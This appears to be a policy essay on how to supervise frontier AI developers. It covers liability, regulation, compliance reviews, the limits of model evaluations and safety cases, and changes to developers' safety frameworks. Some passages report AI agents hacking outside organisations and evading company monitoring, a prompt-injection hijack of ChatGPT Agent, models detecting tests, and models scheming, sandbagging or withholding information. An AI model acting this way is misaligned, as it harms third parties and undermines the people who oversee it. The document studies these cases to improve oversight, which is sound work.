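These incidents show that models can act against their developers' wishes, harm outsiders before any public release, and go unnoticed for weeks. They do not by themselves show that a model could cause a catastrophe, but a more capable model could do much more damage through the same gaps in oversight.

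### Harm without a clear violation

Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions, so if an OpenAI employee had broken into the Medicare portal, the police would have had an obvious suspect. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agent to break in, and crimes of this kind usually depend on what a person knew or intended. The government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reported that by November OpenAI seemed unlikely to face any penalty.

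OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such a breach, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to report. The Australian government now plans to create that duty, along with a regulator that can evaluate models, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. US state laws might not have required a report on the Hugging Face breach either, since nobody was hurt.

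Australia is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, an approach Britain has used against bribery since 2011. A British company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that the directors knew. An AI version could make a developer answerable for an AI agent's conduct without anyone having to decide what the agent intended. A court would have to decide which procedures are adequate, which is also the hardest part of supervision.

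### Why a company may decline a worthwhile safeguard

A legislature could leave precautions to developers and make them pay for any harm they cause. The following example, with invented numbers, shows the main weakness of this approach.

Larkfield can spend $300 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. That would reduce the expected damage to society by $1 billion, far more than the safeguard costs. If Larkfield could pay for the whole catastrophe, it would have a good financial reason to buy the safeguard.

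But suppose Larkfield could pay at most $20 billion, even with insurance. The safeguard would then reduce its expected liability by only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. That is $100 million less than the safeguard costs, so a company that considered only its own money would not adopt it.

The safeguard would pay for itself only if Larkfield had at least $30 billion at stake, or $60 billion if the victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm to Larkfield and winning in court. Once the damage exceeds what Larkfield can pay, further damage costs the company nothing, a point the law professor Gabriel Weil makes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

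Some real developers are probably in this position. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but many startups plausibly could not. Trout works for an AI insurance company and used figures from mid-2025. The leading startups have grown a great deal since then.

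Trout nonetheless concludes that inability to pay is not the most important problem, because developers are also racing for customers and their founders tend to be overconfident. Suppose the safeguard delays Larkfield's next model by two months, and $900 million in profit goes to a rival. Society loses little, because the customers still get a model from the rival. For Larkfield, however, the safeguard now costs $1.2 billion and saves at most $1 billion, so it would decline the safeguard even if it could pay for the entire catastrophe.

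Managers care about more than money, and most would not want to be responsible for a disaster. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026 without a court order, even though the pause delayed its work and cost it money. The earlier example therefore doesn't predict what every developer will do, but it shows why the threat of lawsuits gives them too little reason to be careful.

### Liability and regulation together

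The economist Steven Shavell worked out the general version of this problem long before frontier AI existed. In the model that Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set out, a company spends *x* on precautions. The chance of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as spending rises, and the accident would do harm *h*. Society wants the company to choose the *x* that minimises

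*x + p(x) · h*

A company that faces only lawsuits minimises something else:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm, *y* is the value of the company's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the last two. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the company spends too little. In the Larkfield example, *h* is $100 billion, *y* is $20 billion and *q* is 1.

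Regulation has a different weakness in the model. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the range across the industry and must set one standard for everyone. Suppose a second developer, Osmer, could cause at most $10 billion of harm and could pay for all of it. The same safeguard would be worth only $100 million at Osmer, so Osmer should not buy it. Under liability alone, neither developer buys the safeguard, though Larkfield should. A rule based on the average harm of $55 billion makes both buy it, which is right for Larkfield but wastes $200 million at Osmer. Society is still $500 million better off than under liability alone.

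An official who could inspect both companies might require the safeguard only at Larkfield, for a total gain of $700 million. This is a good argument for supervision over uniform rules, because Shavell's regulator does badly only because it lacks information about each company. The argument holds only if supervisors can learn enough to tell Larkfield from Osmer and supervision costs less than the waste it prevents.

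Shavell found that combining a minimum standard with liability is often best. The standard requires more of companies that would otherwise do too little, and liability encourages companies with more at stake to go further. But if companies could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, liability would add nothing to the standard.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first factor favours liability, because developers know their models better than officials do. Companies' ability to pay and victims' likelihood of suing both favour regulation. Hugging Face could not have sued OpenAI on July 16, because it did not know that OpenAI's models were involved, and Australia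 did not know for 84 days that it had anything to sue over. Courts cost less than an agency while nothing goes wrong, but an agency would have only a handful of large developers to supervise.

### Could stronger liability do the job?

Weil (2024) thinks changes to the law could solve much of this. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. According to Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. An advantage of strict liability for AI is that courts would not have to decide how careful a developer should have been, which experts cannot agree on.

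Some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil would have courts award punitive damages after near misses, while the developer still has the money. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

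US courts would have to change how they award punitive damages to do this. They usually require malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to award many times the actual loss. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could remove these obstacles.

Estimating the risk is a harder problem for the jury. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI and the jury had to decide how likely OpenAI's testing practices were to cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. An answer of 0.01% would add $100 million to the award and 0.1% would add $1 billion, but the jury would have no good way to choose between them based on the incident.

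Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate and must make it earlier, with less information. This argument is strong for expensive safeguards but weaker for cheap, obvious precautions. For example, a supervisor would not have needed to estimate a probability before asking OpenAI why its monitoring software was not running on tests of its models' hacking ability.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with higher coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither buy insurance nor bear the risk itself could not release its model. Insurers would then have their own reasons to examine developers' safeguards, much as a supervisor would. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a requirement that took effect only at release would have come too late.

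Weil accepts that the approach works poorly if disasters arrive without near misses, or if the precautions that prevent small harms don't prevent large ones. Lawsuits also give companies another reason not to look for danger. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for AI lawsuits but calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan therefore considers advance regulation urgent.

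Stronger liability would still be worth having because it would compensate victims of smaller harms and push the richest developers to do more than an agency required. But it cannot replace supervision as long as victims may not know who harmed them and the worst losses exceed what a developer owns.

### Nuclear plants, chemical plants and banks

Other industries also have to guard against very rare disasters. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, most of them neighbours with no connection to the plant. Its owner, Union Carbide, later settled for $470 million, a small sum for so many deaths. In 1990 the US Congress ordered accident-prevention rules for chemical plants. These require companies to analyse how a major release could happen and to plan against it, much as a safety framework does.

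A company can get better at preventing frequent, small harms without getting better at preventing rare, large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that its plants were safe from explosions. A drop in falls and cuts was little evidence that the pressure in a tower was safe. Larkfield could make the same mistake by citing a drop in everyday misuse as proof that its biology safeguards worked.

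Banks have a purely financial version of the judgment-proof problem. If a bank's bets go wrong, its shareholders lose only what they invested, and depositors or the public bear the rest. Regulators therefore require shareholders to put up more of the bank's money, which raises *y* in Shavell's model. Larkfield would likewise buy its safeguard if a law made it keep at least $30 billion at stake, but that is more than Trout thinks commercial insurers would cover. The method does not always work for banks either. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, although supervisors had already identified many of its weaknesses.

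The nuclear industry is the closest comparison. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US plant operators carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident at any plant, with their liability capped at a total of about $16 billion. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because the public would bear the largest losses. Weil thinks a cap makes more sense for reactors because engineers know how to make them safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe.

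That gap in knowledge separates AI from these industries more than the rarity of disaster does. Engineers can use the known failure rates of a reactor's pumps and valves to calculate how it might fail. A reactor also runs for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. And an attacker can keep trying new ways around a model's safeguards.

As well as calculating risks, nuclear regulators study events that could have led to a meltdown, because a year without one is weak evidence of safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Nobody was hurt, but the regulator treated it as a serious warning and ordered inspections at similar plants. US operators must notify the regulator of serious events within hours, even if nobody is harmed.

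## What counts as evidence that a developer complies?

An agency that supervises a frontier developer has to find out whether the company followed its framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the model is safe enough. Company records and interviews can show fairly well whether the company complied, as they do in bank supervision. Deciding whether the framework is adequate takes expert judgment about how it would work in practice. The evidence on actual safety is the weakest, because it consists mostly of tests that a model may distinguish from real use and the absence of a catastrophe so far.

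The answers can differ. Larkfield could follow its framework exactly even though the framework was inadequate, for example because it didn't require testing the model with web search switched on. The model might still be harmless because it is bad at biology. Or Larkfield might follow a framework that most experts admire and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to look for.

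### What an examiner can look at

| Main question | Evidence | What it can show at Larkfield | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance** | Decision records | Who approved the release, and what they had read | Staff may write them afterwards or leave out objections |
| | Access logs | Who opened the model's weights | A thief with an employee's password looks like the employee |
| | Interviews | Whether staff follow the procedure on an ordinary day | Staff may fear their managers or rehearse their answers |
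| | Whistleblower reports | A step that managers skipped or hid | The person may know only part of the story |
| **Adequacy** | Evaluation logs | Whether the trial gave the model enough time and tools | The company may keep only the run that went well |
| | Incident reports | Whether safeguards fail in ways the framework did not foresee | A company that looks less carefully reports fewer incidents |
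| **Actual safety** | Repeated tests | Whether outsiders get the same result | Repeating a weak test repeats its weakness |
| | Safety case | Whether the argument for release holds together | Its authors usually want the release to go ahead |

Most of these sources bear on more than one question. An evaluation log can show that Larkfield ran the trial it promised, which is evidence of compliance, and also that the trial gave the model too little time to reason, which is evidence about adequacy.

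An examiner often learns most by comparing sources. Suppose the committee's minutes record that it studied the trial results on May 3, but the evaluation log dates the last grades to May 5. Each document looks fine by itself, but together they suggest that the committee approved the release before the results were complete. The person who took the minutes might be able to explain the discrepancy, which could be only a typing error. The examiner can compare the documents only if the agency has a legal right to see both.

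### Outside reviews of compliance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed plan for checking compliance. It addresses voluntary reviews, but an agency or a legally required auditor would also have to make most of the choices it describes.

One choice is how much the reviewer sees. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

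- **Structural** evidence covers how the company means to govern itself, such as organisation charts and board minutes.
- **Procedural** evidence covers how it puts its policies into effect, such as internal reports and approval emails.
- **Operational** evidence covers daily practice. The reviewer interviews staff, sits in on meetings, or follows one task from start to finish.
- **Technical** evidence comes from the models and computer systems, and includes evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

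At Larkfield, structural evidence would confirm that a committee must approve each release. An approval email would show that it did so in May. A reviewer who followed a case through with the scientist who ran the trial might learn that the graders knew which plans came from the group using the model. Rerunning part of the trial would show whether that affected the grades. Each step gives the reviewer more confidence but takes more staff time and exposes more secrets.

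The reviewer also needs specific commitments to check. A promise to keep a safety case accurate after release is too vague to test. The company can break it down into controls, or specific measures, such as naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter, and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of these controls. The findings are much clearer as a result, but a company that designs its own controls can choose easy ones, and rigid controls may not suit the next model.

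No existing type of firm is well equipped to handle a whole compliance review. Homewood and colleagues compare the four largest accounting firms with AI evaluation firms, consultants, AI auditors, security auditors and law firms. The accounting firms have done many compliance reviews and know how to handle sensitive information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand frontier AI but have less experience with compliance reviews and sensitive information. A sensible compromise is for an accounting firm to lead the review and hire an evaluation firm for the technical work. This leaves open who should choose and pay the reviewer.

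After the review, the company could disclose nothing, announce only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned corrections. It could also give officials more than it gives the public. Fuller disclosure reassures outsiders and puts pressure on the company to fix what the reviewer found, but it can reveal security weaknesses and make staff more guarded. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers cannot see the missing text and must rely on the assessor's word that it would not have changed the findings.

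Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because studies in other fields have found that people work more carefully when they expect an audit. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management. A review also gives a company's board an independent account of what its staff are doing, and gives rivals some evidence that they are not alone in taking precautions.

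The drawbacks of third-party review include cost and security risks. One study counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer can also reach the wrong conclusion, either passing a company that broke its promises or damaging the reputation of one that kept them. Staff may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about their confidentiality agreements. Anonymous surveys and private interviews can help.

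Vague commitments are probably the most serious obstacle to judging compliance. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as speculative and subject to refinement. A reviewer can say little about whether a company kept a promise that allows almost any conduct. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that were too unclear to check. This would take very little work, and an agency could use the list to decide which parts of a framework to send back.

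The depth of a review matters more than the fact that one took place. In the lightest version the paper describes, an accounting firm reads structural documents and the company announces that it has been reviewed. At Larkfield, such a review could confirm that the committee exists without showing whether it ever rejected anything, yet the announcement might reassure people more than it should. Much deeper access can uncover faults that an organisation chart would not reveal. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks with OpenAI's code, documents and engineers and found several ways for an AI agent to avoid the company's monitoring.

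### What a clean sample can show

Reviewers can rarely read everything, so they take samples. Sampling works well for bank records but poorly for catastrophes.

Suppose an auditor draws 300 customer files at random from a large bank and checks whether staff verified each customer's identity. Every file is in order. If the true share of faulty files is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* good ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, the auditor sets that chance at 5% and solves for *p*:

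*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 files this comes to 0.99%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the bank's files are faulty. The approximation 3/*n* gives 1%.

Suppose that five frontier developers have operated for four years without a catastrophe, for a total of 20 company-years. By the same formula, this record does not rule out an annual risk of up to 13.9% per company. If every developer ran a risk that high, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the industry would be more than 50% each year.

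The risk could be close to zero, and other evidence might give good reason to think so, but we can't tell from the clean record alone whether it is that low or as high as 14%. Even if the true risk were 5% a year at each company, 20 company-years would pass without a catastrophe about 36% of the time. To exclude a risk above 1%, the five developers would need about 300 clean company-years, or 60 years each.

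The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that the risk stays constant. The bank's auditor can come close to meeting both conditions, because the files already exist and drawing them at random keeps a cluster of errors by one careless clerk from biasing the result.

Developers train their models in similar ways and hire from the same small group of researchers, so they may all have overlooked the same danger. Company-years are therefore not independent random draws, and five years at five companies may provide little more evidence than five years at one.

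Constant risk is an even worse assumption, because the companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If the annual risk had doubled every year, the same four clean years could not rule out a risk as high as about 28% per company in the fourth year. If the doubling continued, that figure would be 57% for the coming year, which is the one an agency would care about.

Sampling is still useful for things that happen often. For example, an examiner could draw 300 alarms from OpenAI's monitoring and check whether staff had followed the company's 30-minute rule. If the sample showed no violations, that would be good evidence that staff usually follow the rule.

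But a low error rate can be more serious for a safeguard than for a filing system, because an attacker can keep trying. A bank that lacks identity checks in 1% of its files has a modest problem. If Larkfield's classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their odds may be better.

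### Why model tests prove less than account records

Tests of AI models lack some or all of the advantages that a bank's account files have as evidence. An account file does not change because an examiner opens it, the examiner can usually compare it with a correct answer, and a file from March remains good evidence of what the bank did in March.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on what such tests can establish, borrows three ideas from measurement theory that help explain the difference. It asks whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure, whether its setting resembles real use, and what conclusions the result can support. Larkfield's trial has problems with all three. The graduates planned their work on paper, which is easier than doing it in a laboratory. They were volunteers with limited time, unlike a determined attacker. And even if the model had not helped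 them at all, it might still help someone else.

A test can miss an ability or a flaw because the testers did not try the right thing. In July 2025, experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the experts first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An honest report written before that further work would have wrongly said that attackers could not use the flaws.

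Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI sensibly paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added more monitoring before restoring limited access. Anyone who had relied on the earlier evaluations would have judged the model too favourably.

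A more unusual problem is that a model may know it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

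These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but not how often the question comes up in a model's reasoning unprompted. The examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's own traffic. Still, newer models seem better at the task, so the problem is likely to grow.

It is less clear whether a model behaves differently once it recognises a test. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on training meant to stop models from deliberately withholding or distorting information. In the tests, the rate of this behaviour in the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that some serious failures remained and that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. Experiments described in *The Evaluation Differential* support the concern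 about test recognition. Covert behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and less common when they inserted the thought that it was being tested.

*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that controlled robots, provides weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models with freely available weights showed a similar pattern. The models might have been more cautious because they thought they were being observed, but the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. Overall, the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model guessed that it was being evaluated and considered refusing, but poured a liquid because it decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to.

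*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews further experiments, whose results are also mixed. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of several models. Another suggests that a model can behave more safely in evaluations because of what it learned about them in training, even when it writes nothing about being tested. Reading a model's reasoning therefore can't reliably rule out this effect.

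An examiner can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin to every score, because the effect varies in size and even direction. A model might behave well because it detects signs of a test, behave badly because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences, or deliberately do poorly to seem less capable. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how easily models can recognise each evaluation alongside the result. An agency could require this now. It would not fix a weak test, but it would help officials identify which results to trust least.

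Even a good test result goes out of date when the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools, or when users discover better ways of prompting it. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent mattered because the model could act on websites where the user was logged in, and a test of the same model in a plain chat window would not have revealed them. METR's risk report gives the dates its assessment covers, February 16 to March 16, 2026. For the same reason, Larkfield's trial results should carry a date and a description of the model's tools, and the company should have to explain after any large change why the results still apply.

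Evaluations are still useful. If Larkfield's model gives the graduates substantial help, that is strong evidence of danger, because one success proves that the model has the ability. A reassuring result is less conclusive, because a failure may have many explanations.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A developer can present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument like the one Larkfield's staff wrote for the committee. British regulators have used safety cases since the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. At their best, they make a company explain why its evidence supports its conclusion. They can fail when producing the document becomes the goal, as the loss of a British military aircraft showed.

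On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire-suppression system and that the crew could not reach. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

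BAE Systems, which manufactured RAF Nimrod XV230, and a Ministry of Defence team completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before the accident, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The summary of the Haddon-Cave review, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

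*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case went wrong. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few of them knew it existed. It did not properly address 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years without a disaster, so they looked less carefully for the fault that eventually caused one. The calculation about company-years gives a reason to avoid this inference.

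Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He found that military safety cases in general were too long and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Their writers set out to show that equipment was safe when they should have looked for what could make it unsafe, and auditors tended to check how a safety case had been produced, not whether it was right. A witness at the earlier inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had said that railway auditors also followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Auditors checking Larkfield's compliance could fail in the same way, by confirming that the committee read the safety case without judging whether its argument was sound.

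The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a related criticism of safety cases for AI. He thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue that its system is safe may well stop investigating once it has a plausible argument.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this criticism but reply that it describes bad practice. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand, and written with help from the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would assume from the start that the equipment was safe. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014) reported that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, though not the new name. The MAA's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter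 on the pitfalls of safety cases, and Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies this defence to AI. The paper argues that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life, so Greenblatt's objection applies mainly to the version AI researchers have adopted, which tends to be produced once a model is finished, to justify releasing it. An aircraft, the paper points out, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over years of development, and the absence of crashes during testing is only part of the argument for its safety.

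A developer following this advice would begin the safety case before training. Larkfield might record why it kept some biology papers in the training data, what it did to reduce the resulting risk, how much risk remained, and who accepted it. After release, it would add its monitoring results. An examiner could then see whether the evidence had changed any of Larkfield's decisions, which is much harder to fake than a well-written document.

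Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The argument is important because someone has to explain why a model that failed certain tests would also fail in the hands of a skilled attacker. That explanation has to consider whether the tests missed some of the model's abilities, whether the model recognised that it was being tested, and whether the results are out of date. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used a similar case, for a model supposedly unable to help with cyberattacks, to study how much confidence such an argument deserves.

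The defenders argue persuasively that paper safety is avoidable, but they do not show that good safety cases prevent accidents, and their argument relies on industries with established safety standards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no comparable standards from which to derive specific requirements. An AI safety case is therefore best treated as a guide to what an examiner should check next. At Larkfield, the examiner could ask which risks remain open, whether the people who run the classifier helped write the document, and what test result would have stopped the release. If nobody at the company can answer the last question, the safety case probably had little influence on the decision to release.

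## How would the agency set requirements and examine developers?

The agency would set minimum requirements for every framework, leave each developer to write the rest, and raise the minimum as it learned what works. Its staff would monitor each developer throughout the year, mostly by reading reports and asking questions, with a few deeper examinations. The Federal Reserve supervises the largest US banks this way. Much of the checking would have to happen before a model's public release, because developers use new models internally first.

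### Principles, rules and guidance

An agency could regulate Larkfield's biology test in three ways:

| Form | Example | Binding? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principle** | Developers must test adequately for help with biological weapons | Yes | Larkfield and the agency may disagree about what is adequate |
| **Rule** | At least sixty people must attempt the task, half of them with the model | Yes | Larkfield could recruit sixty unsuitable people, and the next model may need a different test |
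| **Guidance** | The agency expects testers to give the model the tools its users will have | No | Larkfield may ignore it, or feel obliged to obey it |

Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as two ends of a scale and argue that different requirements can fall at different points on it. A deadline for reporting incidents can be a rule from the start, because an official needs no technical expertise to check whether a developer reported within 72 hours. The duty to test adequately is better as a principle until experts agree on what makes a good test.

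In preferring principles, Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. These assumptions are in tension, since an agency with too few experts to design a good test may also fail to recognise a bad one. Judging a test is still easier than designing one, though. An examiner who could not have designed Larkfield's trial can still ask why the company tested its model without web search. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires, which seems reasonable for companies that spend billions of dollars on training.

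Binding rules take time, and the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for the first minimum requirements would have to include time for public comment. The agency could publish guidance within days of an incident. But companies that depend on a supervisor's goodwill may treat its guidance as an order, and the agency would then be making rules without public comment. In 2021, US bank regulators adopted a rule confirming that their guidance is not legally binding and that examiners will not cite a bank for violating it. An AI agency should probably make the same promise and turn any guidance it wants to enforce into a rule.

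Having no written requirements at all can be worse for developers. In August 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal regulation. The blueprint says the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified.

### How developers have revised their frameworks

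Without a minimum standard, a developer can weaken its framework whenever it likes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. For example:

- Google's February 2025 framework defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 the company replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates". Its announcement described the definitions as sharpened.
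- OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Its April 2025 version leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this.
- Meta's 2025 framework labelled its response to a "high" risk model "Do not release". The April 2026 version changed the label to "Deploy with mitigations" and requires strong evidence that the safeguards work. Meta's list of changes stated this openly.
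- xAI had made deployment conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general criterion and published no account of the change.

By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its earlier framework with a new text that no longer covered models that only matched the existing frontier. The version number stayed the same, so a reader who had downloaded the document in February would have had no reason to check it again.

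Developers' accounts of their revisions often left changes out. In the eight revisions that came with an account, developers did not clearly identify 64% of the substantive changes, and for 30% they did not even vaguely mention the general topic. They were also less likely to clearly identify changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

Language models did much of the classification behind these figures, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weaker. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes, slightly under half of all changes weakened something. Weakening a commitment is not always a mistake, since the old threshold may have been a bad one. But an agency would want to hear the reasons, and it can ask for them only if it knows about the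 change.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take very little work. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, though not of its largest revision, in February 2026. For one revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two unclear. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers another useful format, which keeps the original wording of each goal the company has completed or changed, with the dates.

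A list of changes shows the agency what a developer has weakened in its framework, and a minimum standard limits how much the developer can weaken it. But a minimum can also encourage companies that exceed it to do less. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying that it was aligning the schedule with its regulatory obligations.

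### A minimum that rises

Under ARI's blueprint, developers first file their frameworks with the regulator. The regulator studies them alongside independent research, technical work by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its own examiners' findings, then sets minimum standards for every framework. It repeats this process at fixed intervals.

The standards would cover five areas of risk: biological, nuclear, and similar weapons; hacking; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. For each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests a model, why the test is sufficient, what result would require it to act, and when it will notify the government. The agency could add areas but not remove any of these.

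The regulator can raise such a standard without writing developers' frameworks for them. Suppose Osmer, the second fictional developer, shows that it can test every model with web search switched on at little extra cost. The regulator could then require every developer to do the same. Larkfield would have to switch web search on in its tests, but it would still choose its own questions, threshold and safeguards.

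A regulator could borrow a good deal from companies' current frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, but a company that adopted the best of the twelve frameworks' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores reflect what companies promise, not what they do, and depend on the researchers' view of good practice.

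The gap between the best existing commitments and the median company was widest in governance, where the best commitments would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. A regulator could close much of this gap quickly, for instance by requiring a named executive responsible for risk, which most of the companies did not have. Copying existing commitments would work less well for risk thresholds, because all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The regulator would have to develop better thresholds itself.

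ARI wants developers to contribute to the standards but not to write them. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that they would meet to set the standards themselves. Developers know the most about their models, but if the minimum standard simply followed industry custom, they could keep it low by all doing little. Several frameworks already measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry.

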